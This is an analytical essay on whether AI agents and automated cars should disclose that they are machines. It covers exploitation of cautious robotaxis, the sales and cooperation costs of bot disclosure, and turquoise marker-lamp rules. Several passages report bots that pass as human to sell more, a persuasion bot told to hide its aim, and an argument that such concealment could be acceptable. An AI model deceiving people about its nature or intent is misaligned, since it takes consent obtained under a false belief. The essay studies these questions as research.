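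The game of chicken is the closest of these to traffic, but its result is among the weakest. The difference was significant on a one-sided test but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided one. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the game with other descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

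In some of the repeat experiments, participants knew that the AI earned money for an institution, so it was a little like a robotaxi working for a company. But the participants couldn't see a passenger who would suffer from their choice. People who would cheat an algorithm may be more considerate towards a car carrying a family.

Exploitation isn't universal either. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran two of the games, including the game of trust, with 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared them with the earlier American participants. They had predicted at least some exploitation in Japan, but the Japanese participants cooperated with AI as much as with humans and felt much the same about exploiting either. A label that invites bad behaviour in Phoenix might have no effect in Tokyo, though games played for a few hundred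 yen are weak evidence of how people behave in traffic in either city.

The 2021 paper also raises the idea of letting machines pass as human so that people treat them better, but warns that people who are never sure whether they are dealing with a person may start to treat real people worse. In the crosswalk example, once 91% of cars are automated, pedestrians begin stepping out in front of human drivers too.

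### Drivers around automated cars

In *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, Peng Liu of Zhejiang University (2022) reports a survey of 998 drivers in China and South Korea, who rated how likely they were to do 11 inconsiderate or aggressive things on the road. They said they were more likely to do them to an automated car than to a human driver.

Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, came closer to testing a label. They showed 956 people a video, filmed from inside a car, of the vehicle in front repeatedly braking for no reason. They told some participants that the car they were watching from was automated and others that a person was driving it. When the question mentioned the car behind, people judged the braking more acceptable, less risky and less immoral if that car was automated. The two groups' judgements did not differ when the question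 mentioned only the front car's behaviour.

Everyone in the study received the same kind of information about the victim before watching, so background knowledge seems to matter less than a reminder at the moment of judgement. A lit marker lamp would be such a reminder. Liu and colleagues suggest that automated cars might need to hide their identity, but that is a large inference from a survey about someone else's driving.

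Other surveys have mixed results. Liu reports that 622 people expected to feel angrier at an automated car than at a human driver who did the same annoying things. But in another of his studies, people were as willing to be courteous and patient with automated cars as with ordinary ones. He also describes a 2019 study by Wong in which drivers negotiated with both kinds of car in nearly the same way, except that they were more likely to keep going in front of an automated car when they thought they had the right of way, as Millard-Ball would expect.

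The evidence from behaviour is also mixed. In a field experiment that Liu summarises, Soni, Reddy and colleagues used a "Wizard of Oz" car, which has a human driver but appears to be automated. Other drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of this car than in front of an ordinary one, and pulled in closer after overtaking it. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites one study in which pedestrians took more risks around fully automated cars because they expected the cars to yield. It also cites a study, based on real-world observation, that found no discernible difference from human-driven cars.

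The largest set of real encounters comes from Waymo's recordings. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds.

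There are reasons to doubt that this is exploitation, though it looks like it. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymos (9.1%) than in front of human-driven cars (14.4%). Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo were also typically going about 7 km/h faster than it, compared with 4 km/h for human-driven cars. A short gap is less dangerous when the car in front is pulling away, because the gap is growing.

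Alhuraish and colleagues also offer an innocent explanation, which they call "implicit recalibration". Drivers may have learned, correctly, that a Waymo brakes smoothly and reliably, and so need less room to feel safe. The recordings can't show whether drivers recognised the car or just responded to how it drove, because all Waymos share the same recognisable look and driving style. Riders quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found their cars overly cautious, which made it easy for other vehicles to cut in front.

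Delivery robots are a useful contrast because nobody mistakes one for a person. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reports a study in which researchers walked alongside robots on the streets of Seoul. People often ignored the personal space they would have given a human, and some casually opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. Yet pedestrians consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside for anybody. This fits the game of chicken, in which people exploit a machine because it yields, and recognising it as a machine isn't enough to make them do so. Pedestrians may also give way simply because stepping around a small robot takes little effort.

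### Eggs, traffic cones and broken windscreens

Stepping out in front of a robotaxi to cross the road ten seconds sooner has a different cause from smashing its windscreen, which saves no time. The two behaviours probably need different remedies, though news reports tend to call both "bullying".

In Denver, police believe one man egged Waymos about 30 times after the company began offering rides there in September 2026. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports that he blocked the cars with his Toyota and traffic cones before throwing the eggs. Nobody has established his motive, but Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, points out that his car was registered to a company that supplies vehicles to Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo, and that he may resent driverless taxis. If so, he exploited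 the cars' cautious driving to protest against them, because the cones work only on a car that will not drive past them.

*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a more frightening attack in San Francisco. One night in May, two people attacked a stationary Waymo with a passenger in the front seat. They shattered the windscreen, and for about ten minutes the passenger couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. A human taxi driver would probably have driven off. People have also set robotaxis on fire and slashed their tyres.

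These cases are weak evidence of how the general public treats robotaxis. Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf, and one person seems to be responsible for most of the Denver incidents. The reports also don't compare the rate of attacks on robotaxis with the rate for ordinary taxis, or for other company property left on the street at night.

The cases are even weaker evidence against a marker lamp. Someone with a grudge against Waymo can identify its cars by their logo, but not by a turquoise light. Signalling ownership may therefore attract more vandalism than signalling machine status. Someone who hates automation in general might attack any car with a lamp, but none of these incidents involved a privately owned car that someone had picked out by its light.

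### More assertive cars

One way to deter exploitation is to make automated cars stop less reliably, but no company could defend programming its cars to hit people more often. In the worked example, a car would no longer be worth exploiting if it failed to stop at least 1 time in 10,000, ten times as often as before.

Hansen, in *Dear Reader*, mentions a developer's suggestion that cars lurch "safely" towards pedestrians who get in the way, but objects that people would soon learn the threat was empty.

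Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, explored using smaller threats. A car can frighten someone by coming uncomfortably close without touching them. To continue with invented numbers, if one fright is as bad as losing the time saved by stepping out 10 times, a car that frightens pedestrians 1 time in 10 cancels the average gain from stepping out.

Their vehicle uses a model called Sequential Chicken, in which the car and the pedestrian approach the same point and repeatedly choose to go fast or slow. Each weighs the time lost by yielding against the penalty if neither yields. The best strategy for both is to choose at random, with a chance of yielding that rises as they get closer but never reaches 100%, so some threat always remains. Once one slows down and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first.

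The researchers tested this with 27 people, who each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well, but only if it treated a clash as no worse for them than losing three seconds. That is understandable, because the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, much slower than walking, and a passenger on board could cut the power at any moment. The experiment had no vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it doesn't show that assertive driving reduces exploitation.

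The study did produce one small example of exploitation. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the participants who caused them all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator. They said they would not have been so aggressive without the guarantee that someone would stop the vehicle.

Assertive driving would not stop people from throwing eggs at the car. It might help a passenger escape an attack, but a car that pushes through a crowd whenever it detects hostility would be far more dangerous than one that stays still.

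### Cameras and fines

Punishment could deter people in the same way as a scare. A fine worth 100 times what a pedestrian gains by stepping out would deter them if they had a 1 in 100 chance of paying it. Robotaxis carry enough cameras to record almost everybody who takes advantage of them, but a fine also requires someone to identify the person and a law against what they did.

The Denver case failed at the second step. Police had photographs and video of the man and had traced his car, but the district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage. Waymo disagreed, since it had taken cars out of service and estimated cleaning costs at up to $2,000. A spokesman quoted by Tangermann said the city was still looking for "the most appropriate legal mechanism to make this behavior stop".

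According to Barmann, Waymo refused to give the footage to the passenger in San Francisco, and the police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges. Prosecution is possible when a company cooperates and the damage is clear. In 2025, the city charged a man with felony vandalism after four recorded incidents involving Waymos.

Lawmakers could crack down on jaywalking or make people who cross illegally liable for the resulting collisions. Liability would probably do little to deter a pedestrian who already risks serious injury. It could affect manufacturers more, by giving them less reason to make their cars so cautious. Neither measure applies to a pedestrian who steps onto a crosswalk where the car has to yield, since that person is only using a right that human drivers often ignore.

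### Who gains from a cautious car

Millard-Ball doesn't regard all this as abuse. In The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), he says self-driving cars would be slower in cities but walking would become more attractive. He compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

He describes three ways cities could develop. Pedestrians might take over the centre, with cars dropping people off at its edge. Governments might protect traffic speeds with fences and fines. Or people might go back to driving themselves, because pedestrians would still give way to human drivers. A label would help pedestrians take over sooner, since they wouldn't have to wait until nearly all cars were automated.

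This defence works best at crossings. When a driver cuts in front of a marked car on a motorway, no pedestrian is safer, and the car behind may have to brake. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, who worked on the 2021 experiments, gives another example in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, saying that if nobody lets automated cars join the traffic, they will create jams at the side of the road.

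Cars may also take advantage of each other. Yvkoff reports Millard-Ball's suggestion that "a Honda might cut off a Toyota, but not another Honda". A label that other cars could read would make this easier, even if no human noticed it.

### Separating the label from the driving

To find out whether labels cause exploitation, researchers need to vary the label and the driving style independently, as the Maryland study did. If people cut in only because of cautious driving, the label will make no difference, but if they cut in only because of the label, they will do it even when a labelled car drives like the other cars.

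Millard-Ball's model suggests that labels should matter most in short encounters, such as when a pedestrian is deciding whether to step out, because they let people know that a car will yield before they have seen it do so. Labels should matter least for a driver who has followed the car for several minutes. If they have the same effect in both cases, people are probably reacting to something other than the expectation that the car will yield.

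This would take far fewer miles than a study of crashes. In the Waymo recordings, about 52% of cut-ins ahead of human drivers left a gap of less than 10 metres. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,550 cut-ins ahead of labelled vehicles and the same number ahead of unlabelled ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 52% to 57%. They should also count cut-ins per mile, because a label could lead to more cut-ins without making the gaps smaller.

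Researchers should run the study where people already know how automated cars behave, since a driver who has never seen one yield has no particular reason to test it. They should study vandalism separately by comparing cars with and without the company's logo, because a study that varied only the lamp would miss people who are looking for Waymos in particular.

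## What disclosure costs in trust, cooperation and sales

A company may fear that people will hang up on a phone bot if it says it is a machine. To measure the cost of disclosure, researchers keep the machine the same and change only what they tell people about it. The best-known test is Luo, Tong and colleagues' *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which more than 6,200 customers received tightly scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker.

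Bots that didn't disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. So for every 10 sales by an inexperienced worker, a bot that didn't disclose would have made about 40, and one that did would have made about 8. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, names customer pushback as the main reason companies don't use more of these bots.

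Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it was as competent as the bots that didn't disclose they were machines. The effect was smaller among people who had used AI before and when the disclosure came late.

Late disclosure is attractive to a company, but the result is hard to interpret. Customers may have minded less because the caller had already shown it was competent. Or they may have found it awkward to back out of a conversation that was going well, in which case the delay worked by pressuring them.

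A larger experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice bot call 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the bot disclosed at the start that it was a machine. Responding is a smaller commitment than buying, and the drivers were offered paid work while the customers in the other experiment were asked to spend money, so the difference in results doesn't show that people have become more tolerant of bots.

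Xu and colleagues also gave the bot interjections and filler words, like Duplex's "umm". These raised the response rate by 5.6% and made conversations 25% longer, and they still helped when the bot had disclosed that it was a bot. A company can therefore use them to recover some of what it loses by disclosing, though Walsh's proposed law might forbid them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Sales calls measure what the company loses. To study cooperation, where both sides can gain, researchers often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs, in points, that Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used in *Playing Against the Machine*:

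| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 30 each | You get 0, partner gets 37 |
| **You defect** | You get 37, partner gets 0 | 17 each |

Whatever your partner does, you earn more by defecting (37 instead of 30 if they cooperate, 17 instead of 0 if they defect). But if both players defect, they get 17 each instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating.

When the game is repeated, a partner can retaliate against defection. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, which makes five rounds on average. Two players who cooperate throughout expect 150 points each. A player who defects at once against someone who never forgives it expects 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105. Cooperating is then the better choice, but only for a player who believes the partner will cooperate too.

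In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds with either a human or a bot. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest, so they could separate the effect of how well the bot played from the effect of believing that a partner was a bot.

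People cooperated more with bots (46% of rounds) than with humans (41%) because the bots' algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished persistent defection. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. This effect was not significant in the first round but was in the second and third, regardless of what the partner had done up to then.

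The bots' behaviour also changed. Their algorithm updates its expected payoff during play, and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as that expectation falls. People defected more against bots that had disclosed what they were, which lowered those bots' expected payoffs. Changes in the bots' behaviour may therefore explain some of the gap late in the game.

The researchers hoped that better wording would help, so they told another 190 people that they were playing a bot and that the data suggested people do better if they treat it like a human. The new wording made practically no difference.

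### Cooperation with a machine that can talk

Later studies have often found the same reluctance, which psychologists call the "machine penalty". Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review this work in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* and conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. People can respond to a machine's cooperative moves without feeling obliged to return them, which fits the guilt-free exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found in their economic games.

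Conversation may remove the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 students play the game above, most of them against a chatbot they knew was an AI. Without chat, the students cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. When students could chat every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another student, though the difference was no longer statistically significant by the last three games.

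This result is encouraging for supporters of disclosure, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of disclosure. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so it was an easier partner than a student. Students who chatted with the AI had 120 seconds per round, while those who chatted with each other had 40. Because the first laboratory ran out of volunteers, the researchers ran both the games without chat and the games between students at another university. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect the move to have mattered, but it affects both of their main comparisons.

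The students' most common strategy with another student was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, but with the AI it was to cooperate whatever it did. They may have trusted the AI more, or seen no need to police such a predictable partner.

Other experiments have also found no harm from disclosure. Schanke, Burtch and Ray found no evidence that disclosing a voice agent's nature affected trust in an investment game, where players decide whether to trust a partner with money. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in a group game, people with an AI-labelled teammate reported about as much trust and fairness as people whose teammates were all labelled human. However, they saw only anonymous feedback on the group as a whole, so they couldn't have identified the AI's moves and responded to them differently.

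### Labels that tell people what they know

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran the most careful recent test of AI labels. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent notice before and throughout the chat that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim of persuading them.

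The unlabelled bot moved people's opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the labelled one by 13.1. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label greater than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the bot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People in that group also argued back more and were more willing to see the campaign penalised.

At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who had seen no label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. They therefore learned nothing new from the label, so the results don't show that knowing about the machine makes no difference. A restaurant host who hears a natural voice on the phone may not realize that the caller is a machine.

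A better comparison includes people who are wrong about whether their partner is a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations were about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. This suggests that facts and arguments remain persuasive when people learn that a machine supplied them. Sympathy may become less effective. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, in which a response that made people feel heard lost some of its effect once they knew it came from an AI.

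These findings support the view that intent matters more than machine status, at least for persuasion. They are weaker evidence on the effect of naming the principal, because all three of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups heard that the bot worked for "a campaign promoting this policy", and the third group's notice combined the bot's aim, methods and secrecy. Researchers don't seem to have tested what happens when an agent names its principal and nothing else changes.

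### Trust in the person behind the machine

Disclosure may also reduce trust in the agent's principal. In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), admitting to using AI lowered trust in the person or organisation that did so. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a human had checked the output, or that the AI had only proofread it, didn't prevent the drop.

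Trust also fell when disclosure was mandatory, so lawmakers can't assume that making a label compulsory will protect the person displaying it from a loss of trust.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Those who learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less (2.38 on average, against 2.81). They also considered his way of working less typical, and him less committed and less authentic. The researchers think that working in a less typical way made him seem less committed and authentic, which then lowered trust. If they are right, the loss of trust should shrink as using AI becomes normal, but they measured these judgements without varying them, so the order is partly an assumption.

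Other studies are more favorable to disclosure. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that disclosing ChatGPT's part in writing advertisements affected consumers positively, and *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) finds that only some kinds of AI disclosure reduce readers' trust in news. Like Schilke and Reimann's work, these studies concern people who use AI as a tool, which is quite different from an agent acting on its own.

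Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person admitted it. This is the most useful result for deciding whether to stay quiet, but whether it favors disclosure depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose admitting to AI use lowers a client's trust by 20% and exposure lowers it by 40% (the second number is invented). Staying quiet then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below one half.

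A designer with regular clients may well face worse odds than that, but a bot that phones each restaurant once does not, because the host is unlikely to find out and has no relationship with the caller to break off. Fear of exposure therefore protects bystanders, such as the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, less than it protects customers.

### Harm, or consent under a false belief

Companies can read these results as showing that disclosure does harm, because the machine is equally good either way and people who turn it down over a label are worse off. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people who cooperated more with the bots also tended to earn more. A truck driver who ignores a bot's call may miss a job he would have been glad to take.

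On this reading, the label triggers a prejudice. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding a machine's identity to the blind auditions that orchestras introduced so that juries couldn't favour men. They stress that machines have no claim to fair treatment, but argue that orchestras also wanted to hire better players, and that people might accept not knowing whom they are dealing with if it gets them better results.

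On the opposite reading, the undisclosed bots never had their customers' consent. If disclosure would have prevented four in five of their sales, most customers agreed to buy only because they believed the bot was a person. The fall in sales measures how much the company gained from that false belief, and disclosure takes away nothing the company was entitled to.

Both sides can accept the experimental results, because a fall in sales shows that people care about a fact, but not whether they have good reason to. Someone selling a house will get lower offers after mentioning the damp, and perhaps also after mentioning that the neighbours are foreign, although only the damp affects what the buyer is getting.

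So it matters what the machine is used for. A customer who relies on a salesman's judgement about which loan to take has good reason to ask whose judgement it is, while someone only confirming a delivery time has much less.

It also matters who bears the loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs guarantee that less cooperation leaves the two players with fewer points in total: 60 if both cooperate, 37 if one defects and 34 if both do. A lost sale hurts the seller but may leave the customer better off, and a campaign loses when its bot changes fewer minds, though the voters may not.

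How much disclosure costs also depends on the comparison. In Luo and colleagues' study, bots that announced themselves sold about 80% less than bots that didn't, but only slightly less than inexperienced human workers. A company that may not deceive its customers must choose between an announced bot and a human caller, and disclosure looks much less costly in that comparison.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that the people who deal with the machines must decide whether to allow the deception. A bot can't ask permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. A jury at a blind audition can see the screen and knows what it is for, but a restaurant host would have to know that any caller might be a machine, and would then have reason to be suspicious of every caller.

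That suspicion would hurt people too, as Karpus and colleagues warned. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, the 180 participants who played with a human they believed to be a bot also cooperated less. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) warns that people constantly exposed to hard-to-detect AI may become suspicious by default, which is tiring in itself.

The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the same experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), hoped for a default "right to know", at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also warned that pursuing efficiency could mean neglecting the hard-to-measure benefits of dealing with another person.

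The consent reading seems stronger for sales and persuasion, where the machine's owner wants something from the bystander, and the harm reading for routine coordination, where both want the same thing. Researchers could test this by telling customers after a sale that they had bought from a bot and offering to cancel the purchase. If nearly all of them kept what they had bought, their false belief that the seller was human would look harmless, but if most cancelled, it would be hard to claim that they had consented.

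Field experiments are now less likely to show how disclosure affects sales. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study of AI sales agents on commercial websites, every agent identified itself as AI in its greeting, in line with Californian and European law. The study can compare these agents with one another, but it cannot measure the effect of disclosure because it has no comparison group of agents that did not disclose.

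### Labels that people stop noticing

If machines announce themselves everywhere, people will get used to the announcements and respond to them less, which would reduce both their drawbacks and their usefulness. University of Arizona researchers Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty they found will fade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think that even their disclosure of intent may lose its effect over time.

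A label can also become uninformative, even to people who still read it, if companies attach it to everything to be safe. Suppose that half of 1,000 phone calls come from machines, all of which announce themselves. If 10 of the 500 human callers play the same announcement by mistake, a listener who hears it can be 98% sure that the caller is a machine. If 400 of them play it because their company uses AI somewhere in the process, the listener can be only 56% sure.

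Expectations can also distort people's memory of labels. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, nearly 30% of the group shown no AI label wrongly remembered seeing one. People who can't remember whether there was a label are unlikely to notice when one is missing.

If disclosure began to do less harm to trust, cooperation and sales, the reason would therefore be unclear. People might have stopped minding machines, which would be a good reason to require labels, since they would do little harm. Or people might have stopped noticing the labels, which would then protect nobody. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following the same people for months and asking them after each encounter what they had been dealing with. A single session can't show whether people stop noticing labels over time. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 97.8% of the people who saw only the AI label still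 recalled it at the end of the session.

Habituation might also help dishonest operators. Once people expect machines to announce themselves, they may assume that any caller that doesn't is human, so a bot that breaks the rule would be more convincing than before the rule existed.

A truthful answer to a direct question should lose its effect more slowly than a label, because it comes when the person wants to know. But current systems don't reliably give one. *Disclosure By Design* tested AI models in 7,000 text and 42,000 voice interactions and found that how often they disclosed that they were AI varied substantially between models.

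## Whether a marker light can be kept truthful

AI models asked whether they are machines may answer differently from one conversation to the next. A marker lamp on a car should be easier to keep truthful because it has only two states, lit while the automated driving system is engaged and dark otherwise.

Californian and draft UN rules refer to the same specification, J3134, which SAE first issued in May 2019. The current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), gives guidelines for how the lamps should be installed, how they should perform and when they should switch on and off. It is a recommended practice, so carmakers don't have to follow it unless a regulator requires it.

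The lamps are turquoise because no other vehicle light or traffic signal uses that colour. Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025) explains that people can easily tell the colour from traffic lights and emergency lights, and can recognise it quickly. The company adds that turquoise did better than other colours in studies with test subjects, but doesn't name the studies.

Even with an unusual colour, the lamp is truthful only if the car controls it automatically, because a driver with a switch could light it and then use a phone undisturbed. Draft UN specifications from June 2026, titled *ADS Marker Lamps* like the Mercedes paper on road trials, prohibit manual switching. Other cars also have to avoid the colour, which no single carmaker can ensure.

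### Lamps on test cars only

At the end of 2023, Nevada and California let Mercedes test the lamps on cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), a California Highway Patrol bulletin for police officers, describes California's conditions. Mercedes had to own every car and keep one of its employees in the driver's seat. The lamps could be on only while Drive Pilot was engaged, except during static tests and demonstrations. Customers couldn't have the lamps because the purpose was to study how other road users interact with them.

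Germany followed in March 2025 with an exemption that also covers only test vehicles and runs until July 2028. The Californian bulletin gives no end date for its permit, so it is unclear whether the permit is still in force. Under the bulletin, Mercedes must disable the lamps if the permit lapses.

These restrictions ensured that a lit lamp meant the car was driving itself, since Mercedes controlled every car that had one. But a Californian customer who used Drive Pilot on the same road had no lamp, so a Mercedes without a lit lamp might also have been driving itself.

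Mercedes then temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot, Dnistran reported in January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes told WardsAuto that the revised S-Class would instead get an advanced Level 2 system in the United States, while its engineers worked on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. In April, S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop Drive Pilot from both the S-Class and the electric EQS when it revised them later in the year. BMW was dropping its own Level 3 system from the 7 Series, and its head of development said there wasn't enough demand to make such systems profitable.

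So no car on sale in late 2026 seems to use the lamp as SAE intended. The cars most likely to show a similar light are Chinese models that can't drive themselves.

### One colour with two meanings

In a Chinese shopping mall, Smith saw cars from more than one manufacturer with turquoise lamps on their bumpers and mirrors, although the cars had only Level 2 driver support. He warned that if any vehicle displays turquoise without an automated driving system engaged, people can no longer rely on the colour. A police officer who saw an occupant playing a video game, for example, could not tell from the lamps whether the car was driving itself.

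Smith had seen hardly any such cars on public roads when he wrote. But Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto had introduced exterior lamps for driver assistance in 2022, and that others copied it. The Chinese press calls them "little blue lamps". News18a reports that every mass-produced model with one had only a Level 2 system.

Many of these lamps accurately showed that driver assistance was on. But a Level 2 driver still has to watch the road, so the lamps signalled nearly the opposite of what Mercedes meant by turquoise. Huanqiu reports that even some owners thought a lit lamp made the carmaker responsible for any accident. China's Supreme People's Court ruled that out in a February 2026 guiding case, holding that someone who switches on driver assistance is still the driver.

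Some invented numbers show how much damage a second meaning does. Suppose that 1,000 cars in a city are driving themselves with their lamps lit, and no other car has a lamp. A lit lamp is then always right. If another 1,000 cars have the same lamp lit as decoration, it is right half the time. In general, with A lit lamps on cars that are driving themselves and D on cars that aren't,

chance that a lit lamp is right = A / (A + D)

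For 99% of lamps to be true, the city could tolerate only about 10 false lamps for every 1,000 true ones. The real ratio would probably be far worse. CNR's *“小蓝灯”乱象被规范 智驾ADS标志灯迎来新国标* (2026), from China's national radio broadcaster, puts the share of new passenger cars with Level 2 systems at over 70%, while the first Level 3 models were running only in demonstrations in certain areas. One popular Level 2 model with a lamp could easily outnumber all the cars whose lamps are true.

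The share of lit lamps that are accurate also depends on how long each lamp stays on. If the 1,000 automated cars drive themselves only a fifth of the time, but the 1,000 decorative lamps are always lit, an average of 200 out of 1,200 lit lamps, or 17%, are accurate at any moment.

Smith's warning about "any vehicle" is therefore a little too strong, since a few false lamps would hardly matter to a pedestrian. They would matter more to the police, because drivers who want to use their phones have a reason to fit one and would be most likely to turn it on when an officer needs to rely on it.

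### Keeping the colour for cars that drive themselves

On 27 July 2026, China's industry ministry stopped accepting new models with the blue lamps. The existing lighting standard, GB 4785-2019, allows only white, red, yellow and amber on ordinary cars, so the lamps had never been properly legal.

The regulators' complaints went beyond the colour. According to Sixth Tone, a state-affiliated standards institute said that the lamps cause glare at night and that other drivers are more likely to tailgate cars with the lamps or cut in front of them. Zeng Qinglin, who runs the car brand Yijing, wrote that people cut in deliberately because they assume the system will brake. This is the exploitation Volvo feared, but neither the institute nor Zeng gave figures.

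On 20 October, the ministry published a draft standard that would replace the ban on blue with rules for a blue-green lamp. According to Xinhua's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026), the draft would allow the lamp only on cars with a Level 3 or higher system. All of a car's marker lamps would turn on together when the system engages and turn off when it disengages. They would have to stay off while the same car was running at Level 2, and drivers couldn't switch them by hand.

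Wang Yu, who heads a Chinese industry association's secretariat, had argued for this in August. In CNR's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (2026), he says a lamp should come on only when responsibility changes, and should signal responsibility rather than display features. This is a good test for any marker lamp. A Level 2 lamp fails this test even if the car controls the lamp accurately, because switching on driver assistance doesn't change who is responsible.

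To deal with lookalikes, the draft would also bar a car that isn't driving itself from lighting any lamp on a public road that the standard doesn't define. This would stop a carmaker from fitting a lamp in a slightly different blue and calling it decoration. Lamps couldn't display words either, except for illuminated logos, so the draft would rule out the "Braking" displays that researchers have tested as intent signals.

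None of this is in force yet. The ministry is taking comments until 19 December 2026 and proposes to start on 1 January 2028. Cars already sold are a bigger problem, since the July ban covers only new models. CNR reports that the industry expects carmakers to disable or change the old lamps through software updates, and perhaps to compensate owners. If carmakers leave the old lamps as they are, the first true blue-green lamps will appear among many more blue ones, and few pedestrians will be able to tell them apart at night.

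Two UN forums deal with this. WP.1, on road traffic, made the recommendation about status and intention, but Smith notes that it applies to Levels 4 and 5, which leaves out Level 3 cars like the Mercedes.

WP.29 writes the rules for vehicles themselves. It has been moving towards a regulation on marker lamps since April 2025, when the chair of its lighting group encouraged members to draft one. Japan wanted it ready by mid-2026, when WP.29 expected to finish its main regulation on automated driving, according to *TF AVSR* (2025), a report from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts both forums. WP.29 adopted the main regulation on time, as UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records, but the lighting group received a first draft of the lamp regulation only in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, the European Commission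 and the Netherlands then had reservations about turquoise itself and suggested asking WP.1. If Europe settled on another colour, travellers would have to learn two signals for the same thing.

### What a dark lamp means

The UN draft does more to ensure that a lit lamp means a car is driving itself than to ensure that an unlit lamp means it isn't. The September 2026 working draft, again titled *ADS Marker Lamps*, sets requirements for lamps "if fitted" and tentatively leaves countries free to prohibit their use. GlobalAutoRegs describes a version in which the lamps come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that ban them. A car could therefore cross a border and keep driving itself with its lamps off. China's lamp would be optional too, according to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026).

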